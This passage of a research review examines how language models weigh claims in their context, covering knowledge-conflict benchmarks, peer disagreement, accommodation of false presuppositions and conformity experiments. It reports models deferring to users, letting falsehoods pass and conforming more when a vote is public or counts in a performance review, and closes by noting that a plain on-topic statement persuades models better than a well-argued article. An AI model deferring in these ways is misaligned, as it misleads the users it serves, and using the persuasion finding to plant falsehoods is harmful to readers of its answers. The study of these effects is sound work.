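In a later paper, Yaniv measured this discounting. He asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, showed them estimates from other students who were about as accurate, and paid them for accurate final answers. On average, they gave the advice a weight of 0.27, whereas the best weight, calculated afterwards from the true dates, averaged 0.44. Few individual weights were close to 0.27. The students gave the advice a weight of 0.3 or less in 58% of cases and 0.7 or more in 22%.

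Discounting the advice made their estimates only slightly less accurate. Giving it some weight reduced their average error from 56 years to 45. Raising every weight by 0.17, the gap between the actual and the best average weight, would have reduced the remaining error by only 3 to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

Some discounting is also reasonable. In a second experiment, students who knew more history gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own estimate and 0.17 to advice far from it. This matches the calculation for a source of unknown reliability, where a surprising claim lowers trust in the source. Students who knew less history gave close and distant advice about the same weight, and they had less reason to think the error was the advisor's.

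The weight of advice doesn't work for questions such as the running example, because no answer lies halfway between X and Y. Experimenters can instead measure how far a language model departs from the standard by dividing its actual log-odds shift by the shift that Bayes' rule recommends. If the agent is 70% accurate and the model's confidence in the agent's claim rises from 10% to 20%, the actual shift is 0.81 and the recommended one is 1.95, so the model has moved 42% as far as it should.

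### Disagreement with an equal

Yaniv's students gave their own opinions extra weight although their advisors were about as accurate as they were. Philosophers disagree about whether this can be rational. Elga argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) that it can't. He calls someone your epistemic peer on a question if, before thinking it through, you would expect the two of you to be equally likely to be right if you disagreed. On his equal weight view, you should still think this once you do disagree.

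Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. Suppose it is reasonable for one of them to be 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree. After many disagreements, she could conclude that her friend had made most of the mistakes and that she was the better judge. Elga considers it absurd that she could reach this conclusion merely by comparing her answers with her friend's.

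This is consistent with the earlier result that an implausible claim lowers trust in the speaker. That calculation questioned only the agent's reliability and took the model's 10% as given. Suppose instead that the model reached its own answer, Y, by reasoning that has the same 60% chance of being reliable and is otherwise no better than a guess. Before hearing from the agent, it should give Y a 70% chance and each of the other options 10%. When the agent says X, X and Y both end at 44%. The chance of being reliable falls to 37.5% for both the agent and the model's own reasoning. Bayes' rule thus gives both sides equal weight when they are equally reliable.

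Easwaran and colleagues propose combining two equally weighted opinions by multiplying their odds instead of averaging their probabilities. In their example, two people watch a race separately and are each 80% confident that Horse A won. Averaging leaves them at 80%, but each should become more confident after gaining a second witness. Each person's odds are 4 to 1, so multiplying gives 16 to 1, or 94%. Averaging also goes wrong when the other party knows nothing. If an agent gives each of the four options 25%, averaging raises the model's estimate for X from 10% to 17.5%, while multiplying leaves it at 10%.

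The multiplication rule suits people whose evidence is independent. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) describes it as effectively adding the other person's evidence to one's own, at least for opinions about objective chances. If both people have read the same newspaper report, the rule counts that report twice.

Critics of the equal weight view object that it gives too little weight to the original evidence. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, argues that it lets people make irrational beliefs reasonable by splitting the difference between them. He thinks a person who assessed the evidence correctly is in a better position than a peer who misjudged it, and the rational response depends on the evidence as well as on what each person concluded. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, adds that the view undermines itself, because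 philosophers disagree about it and anyone who accepts it should therefore become less confident that it is true.

Elga's view allows peers to treat particular disagreements differently when they have reason to. In an example he takes from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends work out the cost of a modest dinner, and one gets $28 and the other $280. The first can reasonably trust her own answer, because she would have said in advance that if her friend's answer seemed absurd to her, the friend had probably made a mistake. If the friend finds her answer equally absurd, and each of them has sometimes been right in past disputes of this kind, she no longer has that reason to favor her own answer.

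He also denies that his view forces people to give up every controversial opinion. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion. This reply lets Ann keep her convictions, but only by judging Beth on beliefs that Beth also disputes. A model that rated other agents in this way would mostly trust those that already agreed with it.

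For a language model, much of the dispute depends on what the model can check. A model that has multiplied 17 by 23 and got 391 has good reason to keep its answer when another agent says 391 is prime, because such simple multiplications are nearly always right. Both Kelly and Elga can accept this. When neither side has such a check, the model has no good reason to favor an answer just because it is its own. The fairest way to weigh the two answers is by how often each side has been right on similar questions with known answers.

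### Where the 10% comes from

All these calculations start from the listener's existing belief, or prior. A language model's priors come largely from its training text, which can mislead it. Ten thousand pages may repeat one mistaken article, and a model trained on all of them may become as confident as if it had ten thousand independent witnesses. The text also ends on a certain date. If a model remembers Argentina as football champions but knows that another World Cup has taken place since, it should spread its belief over the teams that could have won, even before anyone tells it the result. It will then easily accept the claim that Spain won.

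The listener also needs a prior opinion of the source. Easwaran and colleagues doubt that people who have just met someone have an opinion of them precise enough for Bayes' rule. People also could not keep track of every combination of beliefs that the rule requires. With just two yes-or-no questions and two peers who state their confidence in steps of 10%, there are over 300,000 possibilities. The researchers regard full Bayesian updating as the correct standard and their multiplication rule as a workable approximation.

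It is less clear that a language model has beliefs of the kind the standard assumes. Suppose a researcher asks a model the same question 100 times, with some randomness in its word choice, and it answers X ten times. This could reflect a stable 10% degree of belief in X or depend on how the question was worded. The researcher could instead read off the probability the network assigns to each option or ask the model to state a percentage, but these methods can give different results. A measured probability is more plausibly a belief if it stays about the same when the question is reworded and if answers given 70% are right about 70% of the time.

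Answer frequencies can also overstate confidence. Someone who is 90% sure of Y and wants to be right should answer Y every time. Training a model to predict text encourages it to produce answers in proportion to how often they occur, while later training that rewards correct answers pushes it toward always giving the likeliest one. Suppose a model that always gives its likeliest answer assigns Y a probability of 85% and X 10%, and an agent with 70% accuracy says X. If the model follows Bayes' rule exactly, it will move to 53% for Y and 44% for X, and it will still answer Y every time. A researcher who only counted its answers would conclude that it had ignored the agent.

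## Believing a claim and answering as if it were true

Counting answers can also make a model look more trusting than it is. Suppose a model prefers answer Y but switches to X after an agent says the answer is X. The model may now consider X more likely to be correct, or it may have taken the prompt as a request to repeat the agent's answer, or avoided contradicting the agent. The log-odds shift doesn't distinguish these cases, because it measures only how much more likely the model became to answer X.

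The Great Sphinx of Giza stands west of the Nile. A model can end up answering as if it stood to the east for three reasons:

| What the model does | Example prompt | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Belief: it raises its estimate that the claim is true | "A surveyor at Giza told me the Great Sphinx is east of the Nile. Which bank should I stay on to be near it?" | "The east bank." |
| Task acceptance: it answers from the supplied text because the task asks for that | "A pupil wrote: 'The Great Sphinx stands east of the Nile.' Where does the pupil place it?" | "East of the Nile." |
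| Accommodation: it goes along with the speaker for conversational reasons | "Since the Great Sphinx is east of the Nile, when is the best time to photograph it?" | "Early morning, when the sun lights its face." |

The reply about the pupil is correct. The reply about photographs is decent advice but doesn't correct the user's mistake. The hotel reply sends a traveller to the wrong side of the river, though even here the model might only be deferring to the user.

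A claim in the prompt doesn't alter the model's weights, so even if the model really changes its estimate, the change normally lasts only while the claim is in the context. In a fresh conversation, the model would probably answer "west" again in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter has to keep the claim in the context and change something else, such as the task or the person asking.

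### The same conflict in five tasks

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied the task while holding the conflict fixed. They took questions on which real sources disagree, such as whether most people in the village of Kodimunai work in fishing or in fields like IT and medicine. They asked each model, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct, and kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. This left 177 to 7,250 questions per model. The six models were Mistral-7B, two sizes of OLMo2, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and GPT-5.2.

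The model then saw a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. For a question about the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible rival explanation is the planet's gravity and an implausible one is a dance party. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show how much the task matters:

| Task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
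|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentence that answers the question (F1) | 75.1 | 71.4 | 80.4 |
| Answer only from the passage (accuracy) | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Ignore the passage and answer from your own belief (accuracy) | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Combine the passage with your own knowledge (F1) | 84.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 |
| Report what two conflicting passages support (F1) | 82.3 | 60.2 | 67.1 |

F1 is a score out of 100 that rises when a model gives the expected answers and falls when it omits some or adds others. Contradictions barely affected F1 on the copying task but lowered it on every other task. Models often fell back on their own answers when told to use only the passage, and often adopted the passage's answer when told to ignore it. GPT-5.2 gave its own earlier answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the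 contradiction was implausible.

Obedience can't explain that drop to 33.7%, because the model was told to ignore the passage. GPT-5.2 may have changed its estimate, and it may have been right to, since "correct" here means only that the model repeated its earlier answer. Its score partly recovered when the passages were implausible, which looks like content vigilance. A stricter instruction helped a little, raising Mistral-7B's score on plausible contradictions from 15% to 23%.

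Sun and colleagues also added an explanation of why the passage's answer was right. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 47.2% to 57.4% when it had to use the passage, and fell from 48.5% to 28.1% when it had to ignore it. The model moved toward the passage in both tasks, which helped in the first and hurt in the second, so accuracy in either one is a poor measure of vigilance. Repeating the passage without an explanation also helped models stick to it, and distracted them less than the explanation did when they were supposed to ignore it.

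Combining both sources is the task closest to what a vigilant listener should do, because the model has to report both its own answer and the rival one. When the contradictions were plausible, the five open models chose exactly those two answers at most 2.1% of the time. This is hard to see in the F1 scores, because a model that names only one of the two expected answers still gets 67.

### Can the task reconcile earlier findings?

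Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that studies of knowledge conflict disagree because they put models in different situations. By his account, Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time, while in the later "counter-memory" experiments they followed a fluent contradicting passage about 96% of the time. He also tries to explain why models accept a lone contradicting document but resist it when their own answer also has support, why they almost stop relying on memory when they receive 50 to 100 passages, and why the same conflict calls for opposite answers in different tasks, as Sun and colleagues showed.

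His framework has three "regimes", which differ in what most influences the model's answer. When the model sees a single document, the document's quality matters most. When the model also has its own answer to consider, how well it knows the fact matters most. When the instructions specify a source, the instructions largely determine the answer.

He tested this on five models, using 450 questions about subjects whose Wikipedia readership varied. The "document" was one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." The models saw it either alone before the question or after they had given their own answer. For 100 of the questions, he also told them to use their own knowledge instead of the document.

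| Model | Followed the sentence alone | Followed it after giving its own answer | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 63% |

The last column comes from his breakdown by popularity. His overall figures are higher, at 6% to 71%, apparently because they leave out replies that matched neither the sentence nor the model's own answer. If so, such replies make up about a third of Claude's and half of Gemini's, and models that didn't follow the false sentence often didn't give their original answer either.

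By his overall figures, all five models answered only from the document every time they were told to. Sun and colleagues found that models followed this instruction much less, perhaps because the passages in their study took more interpreting than a single sentence.

The results strongly support the claim about instructions. If the false sentence had convinced Claude, it should often have given the same false answer when asked for its own knowledge, so most of its 99% looks like task acceptance. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the prompt also warned that the document might contain errors, which gave Claude a reason to distrust it.

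There is also good evidence that knowledge matters. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the false one for 95% of the least-read subjects and 72% of the most-read. The difference was similar in three other models and tiny in Gemini. But the follow-up prompt included the words "New source disagrees", so the fall from 99% to 85% may be partly due to those words. The models had also answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so in many cases they lacked the knowledge needed to reject the false answer.

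Jeripity Venkata did not test the claim about document quality, because he never varied the quality of the sentence. He relies instead on a comparison between older studies, which also used different models. His framework plausibly explains why published results conflict, but only part of it has experimental support.

### Letting a false assumption pass

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted without asserting it. Someone who asks "How old is the king of France?" presupposes that France has a king. Linguists say that listeners accommodate a presupposition when they start taking it for granted too. People often do this sensibly, for instance by assuming that a colleague they hardly know has a dog when she mentions taking her dog to the vet.

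A model can let a false presupposition pass even when it knows the relevant fact. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with direct questions about German parties' policies and loaded questions about the same facts, such as whether voters had discovered that a party held a view it actually opposed. GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly but rejected the false presupposition in only 38.1% of its replies to loaded questions. Even for facts on which it had answered all six direct questions correctly, it rejected the presupposition in all three attempts only 53% of the time.

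The researchers suggest that models imitate the way people avoid embarrassing each other. GPT-4o answered 89.5% of direct questions correctly when the correct answer was yes and 63.6% when it was no. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 80.1% and 43.1%. These results are consistent with a reluctance to contradict the user, but a simple habit of answering "yes" would produce the same pattern.

In a companion study, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, varied the false assumption itself. Their 1,104 questions placed politicians at a rival party's conference. GPT-4o rejected the assumption 94% of the time when the politician was doing something unlikely there, such as karaoke, and 74% of the time when the politician was giving a speech. The researchers measured the strength of each influence with Cramér's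 V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one:

| What the researchers varied | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| How likely the activity was | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Political distance between the parties | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| The word or construction carrying the presupposition | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Question, negation or "possibly" | No significant effect | 0.13 |

GPT-4o corrected users more readily about karaoke than about a speech. Politeness alone should have made it equally reluctant in both cases, so the difference suggests that it often failed to notice the plausible falsehoods. Mistral-7B went along with 92% of the assumptions however the researchers worded them.

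These models date from 2024. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested newer ones on about 13,000 claims, with requests ranging from a neutral question to a demand for a report confirming the claim. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly disagreed with 84% of false claims when the question was neutral, 76% when the user called the claim widely accepted and asked for evidence, and 59% when the user demanded a report. The 16% it failed to disagree with under the neutral question is a rough measure of ignorance. The eight-point drop from 84% to 76% is probably accommodation. The further 17-point drop mixes accommodation with task acceptance, because a model asked for a one-sided report may simply write one.

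Making models challenge false assumptions can also make them reject true ones. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) tested methods for making models reject false presuppositions and found that these methods consistently lowered accuracy on questions whose presuppositions were true. The models tended to reject whatever they couldn't verify. This is a problem when users mention facts about themselves that a model can't check, such as having a dog.

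### Which experiments can show a failure of vigilance

A model fails at vigilance when it is free to judge a claim and gives it more weight than the speaker and the content deserve. Many experiments on knowledge conflict don't give the model that freedom, or don't make clear that the model has it.

| Experiment | What it shows if the model follows a false claim |
|---|---|
| The prompt asks for an answer according to the passage | Obedience, which is correct here |
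| A false statement comes before a question, with no instructions | Little, since the model may have taken it for a reading exercise |
| The question presupposes something false | Ignorance or accommodation |
| The same, plus a neutral question that the model answers correctly | Accommodation, or a failure to bring its knowledge to bear |
| The prompt asks for the truth, and the same claim comes from reliable and unreliable speakers | A failure of source vigilance, if the model follows both equally |
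| The prompt asks for the truth, and the same speaker makes plausible and absurd claims | A failure of content vigilance, if the model follows both equally |

By this standard, the experiment with the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" is only weak evidence about vigilance.

Comparing speakers doesn't rule out deference, because a model might go along with an expert out of politeness. Experimenters can test for this by changing who would see the disagreement. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, gave six models a preference for an apple or a banana as decoration, told them that other members of a group preferred the other fruit, and asked them to vote. Four models gave in more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public ballot but gave in much more when the vote would count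 in its performance review. Neither a public ballot nor a performance review is evidence about which fruit is better, so the extra conformity can't be a response to evidence. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) also records agents' private and public decisions separately.

Another option is to attribute the claim to someone other than the user. Northeastern University describes work in which Atwell and Alikhani asked models to judge a decision, such as skipping a wedding, made either by the user or by a friend in the story. If a model judges the same decision differently in the two cases, its judgment depends on who made the decision.

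Scoring also needs care, because experimenters often use a second model to grade the answers. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to grade an answer that matched the passage but recommended dabbing motor oil on a sore tooth. They told it to check only whether the answer matched the reference answer, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. Grading errors like this can make a model appear to follow its context less often than it does.

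### Is there a difference if only outputs are visible?

A sceptic could object that all these experiments compare one output with another. Once we know which prompts lead to which answers, saying that the model believed the claim seems to add nothing to saying that it answered as if the claim were true.

Belief can be understood as a pattern across many outputs, without assuming a hidden state behind them. A model that treats a claim as true only for a particular task should drop it when the task changes. A model that is going along with a user should drop the claim when contradicting that user no longer matters. If the model has changed its estimate of whether the claim is true, it should keep using the claim while it remains in the context, including when it books a hotel or plans a route. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach, measuring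 both what a model states and which action it chooses.

These patterns also call for different remedies. Clearer instructions may be enough for a model that thought it was only being asked what the text says. They won't help a model that believes the claim, because it needs a better way to weigh evidence.

On this view, belief comes in degrees. If a model answers a question about the Sphinx with "east" when booking a hotel and "west" when drawing a map, it has no settled belief on the matter. An experimenter who tested only one of these tasks would overstate the model's belief.

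Bito and colleagues examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, after changing the prompt either to make the ballot public or to tell the model that the others had seen the room. Both changes can make a model conform, but they pushed its activity in different directions in roughly the first 25 layers. This may mean that the model conforms for different reasons in the two cases, but two sentences with different meanings would probably have different effects inside a model even if it conformed for the same reason.

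## Plausibility, coherence and detail in the claim

Three properties of a message might affect whether a model accepts it, whoever the speaker is. Plausibility is how closely the claim matches what the model already believes. Coherence is how well the parts of the message fit together. Detail is the specific information that supports the claim, such as names, dates and reasons.

Suppose a model believes that a museum closes at 6 pm. "It closes at 5 pm" is a plausible correction, and "it closes at 3 am" is an implausible one. A message that gives a closing time of 5 pm and a last admission time of 5:30 is incoherent, which the model can detect without any information about the museum. A message that quotes a sign on the door and gives the date when the hours changed is detailed. These properties can occur in any combination, so a detailed and coherent message could still give the closing time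 as 3 am.

An incoherent message must be wrong somewhere, but coherence is only weak evidence of truth, because a false story can also be consistent. Detail is evidence to the extent that it would be hard to supply for a false claim. A human liar has to invent and remember details, whereas a language model can write a page of them in seconds. Each added detail could also be wrong, so "the museum closes at 5 pm because of a staff shortage" can't be more probable than "the museum closes at 5 pm", even if it sounds more convincing.

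### Swapped names

Some of the first experiments on knowledge conflict unintentionally used incoherent passages. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that each answered a question and replaced the answer throughout with another name of the same kind. For a question about whom the US fought in the First World War, "The United States declared war on Germany" became "The United States declared war on Taiwan". They mainly tested T5, a language model they had trained further to answer questions from a passage, and kept only the questions it got right with the original text.

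They summarized the results with the memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

If a model gives the original answer 20 times out of 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, its ratio is 20/70, or 29%. The ratio ignores the 30 other answers, so it can leave out much of the model's behavior. For example, when a passage claimed that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird" instead of the substitute, "Chile", or the original answer, "the crazy chicken".

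One T5 model, trained on a collection of real search questions, had a ratio of 29.5% on questions from its training set and 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not appear in that set. The model was mostly repeating answers it had memorized in its last round of training, rather than drawing on general knowledge of the world. On training questions, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

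Longpre and colleagues also found that models relied on memory more when their training passages had been less relevant to the questions. This is reasonable, since passages that often lack the answer deserve less trust. Training on passages with swapped names cut the ratio from 29.5% to 2.6%. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, trained a different reader model on several passages at a time and found ratios below 3.6% and 8.5% on two sets of questions. The reliance on memory found in 2021 was therefore largely a result of how those models had been trained.

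The 2021 experiments included an early test of plausibility. Some passages replaced the original answer with one of the wrong type, such as naming the United Nations as the guardian of the gates of heaven. On familiar questions, when a word or name replaced a number or date, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time. It gave the nonsensical substitute more often when the original answer was a name. On unfamiliar questions, the memorization ratio was low for every type of nonsensical substitute, but this doesn't show that the model accepted the substitutes, because the ratio leaves out cases where the model made up a third answer.

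### Whole passages for the false answer

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, argued that swapping names makes a passage too easy to dismiss. If "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the US capital and its Washington Monument, the rest of the sentence still points to Washington. They had a language model write a new passage instead, in four steps:

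1. They asked the model under test a question without any supporting text, and had it write out the background to its answer. They dropped questions that it said it couldn't answer.
2. They picked a rival answer and had ChatGPT write a passage in support of it, which they called "counter-memory".
3. A separate model checked that each passage really supported its answer. In a hand check of 200 cases, this model was right 99% of the time.
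4. They showed the model under test its own passage and asked the question again. If its answer changed, they dropped the question, because the model had no firm belief to contradict. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, this happened for 2.3% to 16.6% of questions, depending on the model.

The model then saw one or more passages and chose between its own answer, the rival answer and "uncertain". The passages could make bold claims. One said that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, that the French government's website lists it as such, and that the royal palace is there.

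The memorization ratios on PopQA show how the balance of passages affected four of the eight models:

| Passages shown | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-7B | Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two for the rival answer | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Two for the rival, one for the model's own | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% | 21.6% |
| One for each | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| One for the rival, two for the model's own | 86.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% | 72.9% |

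When the models saw only a passage that contradicted their own answer, they nearly always gave the passage's answer. The same models tended to keep their own answers when Xie and colleagues made the contradicting passage by swapping names, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2, so the way the passage was written clearly made the difference. The researchers credit the coherence of the newly written passages. But those passages also had more detail, including invented support such as the government website, and the experiment can't separate the effect of coherence from that of detail.

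A more recent result suggests that a claim needs neither fluent writing nor detail for models to follow it. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, newer models usually followed a single, unsupported false sentence. Unlike the swapped passages, that sentence and the generated passages contain nothing that points back to the original answer. Perhaps models resist incoherent claims rather than being persuaded by coherent ones.

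All these figures overstate how convinced the models were. Xie and colleagues instructed the models to answer from the evidence they received, so a model could pick Néma from the options without believing it was the capital of France.

### Are models biased toward their own view?

When the models saw a passage for each side, most of them favored their own answer, which the researchers called a strong confirmation bias. But under Bayes' rule, if the two passages support rival answers equally strongly, their likelihood ratios cancel and the model should keep its prior belief. A model that assigns its own answer four times the probability of the rival should still do so after reading both passages, and should choose its own answer every time. By this standard, ChatGPT's 43% is too low. The comparison is imperfect because the model itself wrote the passage for its own answer, so that passage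 gave it no new information, although nobody told the model that it had written the passage.

The order of the passages also affected the models' answers, which is harder to defend because order is no evidence of which passage is right. Llama2-7B and PaLM2 favored the later passage. Llama2-7B kept its own answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 83% when the rival passage did. For PaLM2, the figures were 39% and 72%. ChatGPT slightly favored the first passage, and order hardly affected GPT-4.

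The models also held on more firmly to facts about well-known subjects. GPT-4's ratio reached about 80% for questions about the most popular subjects on Wikipedia. This is sensible if the model is right more often about such subjects, and it probably is, because it saw them more often in training.

### Distance from the truth

Xie and colleagues contradicted the model without grading how far their answers were from the truth. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured the effect of that distance, using 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each question came with a document containing the answer, which the researchers distorted by different amounts. They multiplied doses, records and figures in the news by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. They gave names slight, significant or comical changes, so Bob Green might become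 Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

In one example, GPT-4o was asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. Without a document, it answered 20 mg. The reference answer is 30 mg.

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

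GPT-4o rightly accepted the correction and rejected the two extreme figures, but it also accepted 45 mg, which is 50% above the maximum dose. Closeness to its own answer of 20 mg can't fully explain this, since it rejected 12 mg, which is closer.

Across questions, models tended to adopt a document's figure less often the further it was from the truth. When the figures were equally far off, Claude Opus followed wrong documents about 30% less often than GPT-4o.

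A model can reject a distorted answer without returning to its original one. From memory, GPT-4o named Tatiana Poutchek as the tennis player Whitney Jones's partner at a 2007 tournament. When a document gave the partner's name as "Sandy Bubbleyumya", the model answered "Sandy Gumulya", which is correct, apparently because it recognized the joke name as a garbled version of a real one.

The paper calls a model's tendency to follow a wrong document over its own right answer context bias, and its tendency to keep a wrong answer against a right document prior bias:

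| Model | Context bias | Prior bias |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 5.7% |

Elsewhere, Wu and colleagues report a context bias of 15.7% and a prior bias of 2.1% for Claude Opus, half the rates in the table. For these lower rates, they seem to have divided by all the conflicts instead of only those in which each error was possible.

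All six models wrongly followed documents far more often than they wrongly ignored them. Outside the experiment, that might be the better error to make. GPT-4o got 47% of the questions right on its own and 94% with a correct document, so ignoring documents that are usually right would make it much less accurate. The benchmark contains many more corrupted documents than a real medical library would, and the models weren't told this. The standard prompt also included an instruction to use the documents to answer. GPT-4 followed the documents less under a looser prompt to use its judgment.

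Some of the benchmark's answers are suspect because GPT-4o wrote the questions. A published example gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating, which would require a speed of more than 700 kilometres an hour. Such errors probably don't change the overall trend, but some of the documents counted as right should have been rejected.

### Confidence in the original answer

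How far a claim should move a listener depends on how sure the listener already was. Wu and colleagues estimated a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the words of its original answer. In all six subject areas, models followed the document less often when they had been more confident, with a drop of between 1 and 4.5 points for every 10 points of extra confidence.

The direction is right, but confidence is only useful if it matches accuracy, and often it didn't:

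| Subject | GPT-4o's average confidence | GPT-4o's accuracy | Llama-3's average confidence | Llama-3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 82% | 58% | 79% | 32% |
| Names | 85% | 45% | 77% | 17% |
| Sports records | 50% | 63% | 76% | 38% |

Llama-3 was about as confident as GPT-4o on drug doses, but it was correct only slightly more than half as often. If both models resisted a surprising claim about a dose to the same degree, Llama-3's resistance would be much less justified.

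The researchers used these probabilities to improve the models' choices. They ranked the model's confidence in its answer without the document against its other answers given without one, did the same for its answer with the document, and kept the answer with the higher rank. They compared ranks because models were nearly always very confident when they had a document to copy from. For GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Across all the conflicts, cases of following a wrong document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, while cases of keeping a wrong answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. On this mix of documents, the fall in the first error outweighed the rise in the second.

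### Persuasive contexts and susceptible questions

The memorization ratio gives one number for a whole experiment. It can't show which messages moved the model most, or which of its beliefs were easiest to move. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined a score for each. The persuasion score belongs to a context c placed before a question q:

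persuasion(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) × ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers a. The first probability, p(a | c, q), is the one the model gives answer a after reading context c. The second, p(a | q), is the average of that probability over all the contexts in the experiment. A score of zero means that the model's probabilities after reading this context are the same as its average probabilities.

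A question's susceptibility score is the average persuasion score of all its contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose half the contexts for a yes-or-no question support "yes" and half support "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 90% after the first kind and 10% after the second averages 50%. Each context then has a persuasion score of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37, so the question's susceptibility is also 0.37. If the model only moved between 55% and 45%, the score would be 0.005. A model that always gave the answer in the context would score ln 2, or 0.69, the highest possible score here.

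Neither score shows whether the model moved toward or away from a claim. A context that lowered the model's probability for the claim it contains would still count as persuasive, even though the log-odds shift would be negative. The scores are therefore better for finding beliefs that are easy to change than for showing whether the model accepted a particular claim.

Du and colleagues applied the scores to 122 kinds of fact, such as capitals and official languages, using six Pythia models. Half of the people, places and things in their questions were real and half were invented. They expected susceptibility to be higher for the invented ones, since the model can't know anything about them. In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, it was clearly higher for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions and 61 with yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size.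 Susceptibility was also lower for facts that appeared more often in the training text, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

Contexts that mentioned the subject of the question were far more persuasive than contexts that didn't. Adding "definitely" to a claim made it more persuasive for yes-or-no questions but generally not for open ones. If models took "definitely" as a sign that the speaker was sure, it should have made claims more persuasive for both kinds of question. The researchers suggest that the word instead makes "yes" more likely as the next word.

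### What wins on real web pages

Invented sentences such as "Definitely, the capital is Oz" differ greatly from the text a model finds in a web search. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web pages that disagree on contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph arguing for "yes" and one arguing for "no", then swapped their order and asked again. A paragraph's win rate was how often the model's answer matched the paragraph's position when it was paired with opposing paragraphs.

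A paragraph's readability and variety of vocabulary had no relation to its win rate in any of the five models. In every model except GPT-4, the best predictor was how closely the paragraph's content matched the question.

The researchers then edited the paragraphs that argued for "yes", and compared the effect with that of adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end:

| Change to the paragraph | Effect on its win rate |
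|---|---|
| Adding information, adding scientific references or making the tone more objective | None, or a slight fall |
| Adding a line saying that the text is about the question | A substantial rise |
| Adding one sentence that makes the paragraph's position obvious | A substantial rise |

Adding an uninformative line about the topic made a text more convincing to models than adding supporting detail did. People, by contrast, care about references and tone when they judge web pages. Wan and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight to relevance.

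This doesn't quite show that the models were gullible. They were told to use only the supplied text, and they had to answer yes or no about disputes that experts haven't settled. A model may then just pick the paragraph whose answer is easiest to find. The models also had no web addresses or publication dates to judge by. References added to a page prove little if the model can't open them, so ignoring them is arguably correct. The result is still useful to anyone who wants a model to repeat a falsehood, because it suggests that a clear statement on the exact question works better than a well-argued article.

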